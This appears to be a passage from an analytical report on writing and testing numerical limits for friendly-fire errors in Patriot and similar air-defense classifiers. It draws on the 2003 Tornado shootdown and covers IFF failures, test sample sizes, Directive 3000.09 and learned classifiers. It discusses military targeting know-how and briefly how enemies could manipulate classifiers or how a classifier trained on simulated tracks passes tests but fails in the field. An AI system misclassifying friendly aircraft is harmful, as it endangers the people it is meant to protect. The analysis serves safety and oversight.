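A secret numerical limit may exist. The public versions of the 1988 investigation, the British summary and the board's summary contain none, but the board's full report is classified. In October 2003 the board's task force heard a briefing that compared the requirements for Patriot with those for MEADS, the planned successor, so the Army had written requirements. The public summary gives only the briefing's title. Raytheon also claimed in court that the Army had set "acceptable failure rates", which suggests that a secret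 figure exists.

### What a limit has to cover

The first step in writing a limit is to choose the unit of exposure. When software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the natural unit is a flight within reach of a battery or, if nobody has counted those, a sortie. For a false track with no object behind it, hours of operation near other radars would be a better unit, because interference between radars could produce such a track when no aircraft is flying. Sixty batteries running around the clock near other radars for 30 days accumulate 43,200 such hours, however many sorties the air force flies.

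An error rate also holds only under stated conditions. A battery that rarely tracks landing jets can meet a limit that it would exceed beside a runway. If the classifier depends on the IFF reply to rule out a missile, doubling the share of friendly aircraft that do not reply roughly doubles the number of false missile labels. The same software can pass a test in semi-automatic mode, with a working data link and an experienced crew, and fail when any one of those conditions changes.

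Someone also has to reset the criteria when a battery moves, and in 2003 the command arrangements left it unclear who was responsible. The Ministry of Defence explains that an air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defense, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries. A headquarters in Qatar oversaw both, and liaison officers linked the air operations center with the land command. Fitting missile criteria to local air traffic takes knowledge from both, so a limit should name one officer who must collect that knowledge and sign the resulting criteria.

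A recent American order on drone defenses shows how a recheck can be skipped. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes its terms. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also accept test results from elsewhere in the government to speed approvals for commanders facing the same threat.

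This is sensible for hazards that do not vary with place, such as a battery pack that can catch fire. For a classifier, facing the same threat is not enough, because local traffic matters too. The missile criteria of 2003 already covered every threat the designers knew of, but the problem arose on a friendly landing route. If a difference in local traffic does not count as a material change, nobody has to examine it.

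### An example requirement

The wording below applies to self-defense against anti-radiation missiles. Apart from the number of sorties, its figures are invented.

> In a campaign of 41,000 friendly and civilian sorties, batteries defending themselves against supposed anti-radiation missiles shall fire on an average of no more than 0.1 friendly or civilian aircraft. They shall engage at least 90% of the anti-radiation missiles on the theater's threat list. Both figures shall hold in every firing mode in use and with ordinary crews, even when up to 2% of sorties fail to answer IFF. On every route in use, no more than 1 in 10,000 aircraft that fail to answer IFF shall appear as a missile to any battery during their flight. A battery without its data link shall fire on an apparent missile only after the track has met the missile criteria for a set time. One named officer in the theater shall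 approve the criteria before the first battery goes live, and again when routes, threats, equipment or software change.

Two percent of 41,000 sorties is 820 silent aircraft, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 they would produce 0.082 false missile labels, just under the limit of 0.1. The calculation assumes that a battery fires at every aircraft mislabeled as a missile, because nobody has published how often Patriot crews catch such errors.

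The requirement includes a minimum engagement rate for real missiles because a battery that never fires would meet the rest of it. Testing this minimum takes far fewer trials than testing the limit on false engagements. If a battery engages all 29 simulated missiles in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it would engage at least 90% of similar missiles.

Here is how the clauses compare with what happened to the Tornado.

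| Clause | Situation in March 2003 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 silent aircraft on every route | A published approach took the Tornado into the missile class | A check of the route would probably have exposed the criteria |
| IFF failures up to 2% | Mode 4 performed badly in the war, at an unpublished rate | None on this flight, but a higher rate would have voided the limit |
| Waiting time without a data link | The battery had only a radio relay through its neighbor | The software would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
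| Ordinary crews | Training covered generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms | None, because the limit takes no credit for the crew |
| One officer approves the criteria | Nobody had fitted them to Iraq | Depends on whether the officer demanded evidence |

The route clause matters most, and testing it could have been a small job. An engineer could have recorded a few days of landings at Ali Al Salem, deleted the IFF replies and run the tracks through the classifier. If half of those landings fit the missile criteria, the chance that none of ten landings would be classified as a missile is 1 in 1,024. If only one in a hundred fit, the engineer would have needed about 300 landings for a 95% chance of catching one. A fault as glaring as this one may show up in an afternoon, although showing that a classifier is safe takes an enormous number of flights. The published findings don't report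 how many other landings would have met the criteria, so nobody outside can tell which case applies.

The waiting time is harder to justify, because a battery without its data link also gets less warning of real missiles. Replays of landings and missile attacks might show that no waiting time protects both the aircraft and the battery. In that case, the battery could switch off its radar instead of firing. This would remove the signal that an anti-radiation missile follows, but the battery would also stop searching for ballistic missiles.

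A critic could also object to the threat list. If intelligence officers believed Iraq had no anti-radiation missiles, the list would be empty, and the safest way to meet the requirement would be to forbid firing on that class altogether. An unlisted weapon could then destroy the radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* mentions the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and attack radars since the early 1990s. Criteria written for fast missiles could miss it. The requirement does not remove this risk, but someone must formally accept it.

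Even a system that met the limit would sometimes shoot down a friendly aircraft. At an average of 0.1 friendly shootdowns per campaign, about one campaign in ten would have at least one, so a single shootdown would not prove that the system had breached the limit, though commanders should investigate it immediately. Two would occur in only about one campaign in 200, so after a second, commanders should assume that the system no longer meets the limit.

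### How many sorties a test takes

If false engagements happen independently at a rate *r* per sortie, the chance of seeing none in *n* sorties is about *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs enough sorties without an error to bring that chance down to 5%, which happens when *r* × *n* is about 3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 41,000, or one expected error in a campaign like that of 2003, would take about 123,000 sorties without an error, equivalent to three such campaigns. Showing that it is below the example's limit of 0.1 errors per campaign would take about 1.2 million, equivalent to thirty campaigns.

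A single false engagement during the test raises the number of sorties needed to show a rate below 1 in 41,000 to about 195,000.

A system that meets the limit can also fail these tests. If its true rate is half the permitted one, it has only a 22% chance of completing 123,000 sorties without an error. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need a system whose true rate is far below the limit, or a test long enough to allow a few errors.

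No military runs tests of 123,000 sorties. When the American services and their allies tested Mode 5 off the East Coast in 2013, they flew 272 sorties in two weeks. They were testing IFF equipment, not firing decisions, but the figure gives an idea of how many sorties a large joint exercise can provide. If those 272 sorties had produced no false engagements, the tester could have concluded only that the rate was below about 1 in 91. At a rate of 1 in 91, a campaign of 41,000 sorties would have about 450 false engagements. Flying 123,000 test sorties would take about 450 such exercises, or 17 years if they ran back to back.

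The tester can save most of this effort by measuring the steps separately. For the example requirement, 1,000 ordinary sorties with no more than ten IFF failures would put the failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence. Another 30,000 tracks with the replies removed, none of them labelled a missile, would put the rate of false labels among silent aircraft below 1 in 10,000. The two tests take 31,000 trials instead of 1.2 million. Removing the replies saves trials because, if 2% of aircraft are silent, it takes an average of fifty ordinary sorties to produce one silent track.

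The tester can be 95% confident in each of the two results, but that guarantees only 90% confidence that both are true. Silent aircraft may also fly differently from others. For example, a jet that has lost electrical power to battle damage may fly home fast by the shortest route, and recordings of undamaged aircraft won't include such a flight.

### Recordings, simulations and deliberate faults

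Recorded traffic is the best evidence about friendly aircraft because it includes the routes, speeds and bunching that test designers tend to leave out. But 200 landings recorded at one base, with no false label among them, show only that the false-label rate there is below about 1.5%. Replaying the same landings adds no evidence. A recording also cannot show how an aircraft would have reacted in the seconds after a missile launch. Recordings may also be missing, as on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, when none of the battalion's data recorders worked.

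Simulation can fill in the gaps between recorded flights. An engineer can vary the angle of descent, the wind and the position of the battery, and can include missiles that nobody would fire over a real airfield. A computer can run a million such tracks, but their value depends on whether the model contains the faults that matter. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false missile tracks that Patriot crews were seeing in 2003, so a million runs on it without a false engagement would have put no bound on how often those tracks appeared in the field.

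In a deliberate fault test, the tester switches off a transponder, leaves out the Mode 1 codes, cuts the data link or runs several radars close together, and watches what the battery does. These tests show what happens after a fault but not how often faults occur, so testers also need maintenance records and data from ordinary flights.

The tests should also combine faults, as happened when the Tornado was lost. Testing one fault at a time might pass a system that fails only when two occur together. Six faults, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, which is manageable for software replay but too many for live flights.

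Live tests with crews remain necessary because a crew's response is part of the firing decision. The crews should not know which tracks are false, or how many to expect. Otherwise the test measures how well they look for errors they have been told about.

### Requirements fixed before anyone has used the system

Hawley blames much of Patriot's trouble on the sequence of steps the Pentagon follows to develop weapons. Officials write detailed requirements at the start, engineers build to them, and most serious evaluation waits until just before a formal review. By then the system is nearly finished, and the program office's schedule and budget rarely allow a redesign. Hawley calls this process an "irreversible waterfall" because little of what testers learn reaches the people who wrote the requirements.

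A limit on false engagement is harder to specify in advance than most requirements. An engineer can choose a missile's range at the start with some confidence, but developers learn how often operators will catch a wrong label, or which friendly routes resemble an attack, only when people use the system. Hawley admits that his own profession gives better advice once a prototype exists, and he wants requirements and designs to change as developers learn. That suggests setting the tolerated number of false engagements early, since it is a judgment about harm, and leaving the criteria for meeting it open until there is something to test.

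Late testing can still stop a bad system. Hawley cites the Advanced Automation System, which the Federal Aviation Administration abandoned after spending more than $3.5 billion on it. Air traffic controllers had been reluctant to accept the system, and tests had cast doubt on its reliability. Patriot's developers had similar warnings from operational tests, but the Army kept fielding the system.

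Poor operational tests are another weakness. The Defense Science Board and Congress's auditors criticized the Army for preparing its test soldiers badly, and in a 1990 review of a sample of tests, Hawley and a colleague found that poor preparation was one of the most common reasons for failure. Because a test often happens only once, test soldiers may not be able to make up for poor training over time, as a unit in the field can.

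The Pentagon's test office has published remarks on Patriot's false tracks and Mode 5 faults, but no rate of false engagement. IBCS, the Army's new air defense network, needs a separate rate for each state of its links, because a rate measured with every radar connected would not apply to a battery that has lost its connection to the network.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort to speed the adoption of autonomous systems. The project's leaders wrote that the military will decide which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance, and that no system will be "declared ready on paper".

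This answers part of Hawley's complaint, since evidence from use would arrive before the large orders. But successes appear in combat much sooner than rare errors do. A unit that destroys 30 enemy drones and hits no friend in 1,000 friendly sorties has shown that its weapon is useful and that its false engagement rate is somewhere below 1 in 330. Until it shoots down a friend, a system with a looser threshold will tend to have a better record than one with a stricter threshold.

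### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on such failures is Directive 3000.09. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was written partly to establish guidelines to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept that aim. Although the crew that shot down the Tornado fired on purpose, the shootdown was an unintended engagement in the plain sense of the words, because they did not intend to hit an aircraft.

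Taken literally, a requirement to "minimize" false engagements would forbid a battery from ever firing. It also sets no limit to test against. A program office can say it minimized false engagements as far as its budget and schedule allowed, and a tester has no number with which to dispute this.

The directive classifies weapons by how much they do without a person. Just Security explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, which falls between the two, acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. By these definitions, Patriot seems to be semi-autonomous in one firing mode and operator-supervised in the other, so switching modes can change a battery's category. A limit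 tied to the weapon's category instead of its mode would not account for that change.

All these weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats defended its vagueness in 2016 by saying that the right level depends on the situation. Just Security lists the factors that determine it, including the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the system might fail. These are sensible headings for a requirement, and each could include a figure or a test. An air defense command can still write a strict standard for its own batteries when the standard for the whole military is flexible.

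The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but there seem to be no news reports of a new text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the memorandum would speed up the adoption of AI and ensure that systems in the field are robust and controllable.

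A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews could cause friendly fire. He credited the 2023 directive with procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic bounds, let people stop them and resist enemy manipulation. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including shots that follow a recommendation from AI software. His letter does not propose a number either, but publishing a tolerance would be one way to answer him.

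### Learned classifiers

Programmers wrote Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles. Developers of a learned classifier instead train a program on many labelled examples, from which it derives its criteria. Just Security reports that the drones Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 used computer vision to identify and prioritize targets, a task for which developers now usually use learned software.

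Most of the example requirement would apply unchanged to such a classifier. A false label does the same harm however the software produced it, and the calculation based on 123,000 sorties doesn't depend on how the classifier works. The share of real threats matters just as much. A classifier trained on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft will report missiles far too often in a sky with thousands of aircraft for each missile, unless someone corrects for the difference.

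A learned classifier might have done better in 2003 in one respect. It can learn the combinations of features that real missiles show and classify other combinations as aircraft, instead of using one broad range for each feature. It usually also produces a score, so engineers can choose the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on recorded traffic.

The British Board's remedy is harder to apply to a trained classifier, which has no written ranges to make "tauter". Engineers can raise the threshold, retrain the classifier on local traffic, or add a few written rules, such as a minimum speed below which no track may count as a missile. The written rules are the easiest to check, and the officer who approves the criteria could read them but would have to rely on test results for the rest.

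Those results depend on the quality of the examples. Recordings of real anti-radiation missiles attacking a radar are rare, so developers would have to simulate many of them, while recordings of friendly aircraft are plentiful. If the simulated tracks are smoother than real radar data, the classifier may learn to label smooth tracks as missiles. It would then do very well in any test that used the same simulator, but in the field it could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile when calm air makes the aircraft's track smooth. Testers should therefore keep some recordings, preferably all those from one theater, away from the developers.

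Software updates make the limit harder to test because a record of sorties applies to only one version. At the pace of 2003, it would take 30 months to observe the 1.2 million sorties needed for the example's limit. Changing a single written range affects only tracks near that range, so engineers can work out which old results still hold, but retraining can change the label of any track. A developer who retrained every three months would collect about 123,000 sorties on each version, which is enough for the looser limit if no error occurred but never enough for the stricter one. Replaying a fixed library of old tracks after every update would catch many new faults, but only of kinds that the library contains.

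An error rate measured in a test also applies only if future traffic resembles the test traffic, and an enemy has reason to make it different. Gallego warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded systems so that host countries would restrict American forces. Hand-written criteria have the same weakness, which an enemy could have exploited in 2003 by jamming friendly IFF replies. But even the developers of a learned classifier may not know which small change in a track flips the label. Testers can hire people to search for such changes, and should report the results separately from the error rate, because the number of successes in a deliberate search is not a rate per sortie.

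The label may also come from a system far from the launcher. Just Security expects autonomy to spread across connected platforms, which would make rules written for a single weapon harder to apply. American doctrine has begun to allow for this. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that guidance approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, although a Pentagon official said a human is always involved in critical decisions today.

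Under such an arrangement, the whole network would operate much like Patriot in automatic mode, whatever mode the firing battery was in. A launcher crew that receives a "hostile" classification from elsewhere needs to know which sensor and which classifier version produced it, and whether a second report came from different data. Two classifiers trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake about the same aircraft, much as two Patriot batteries did on 2 April 2003.
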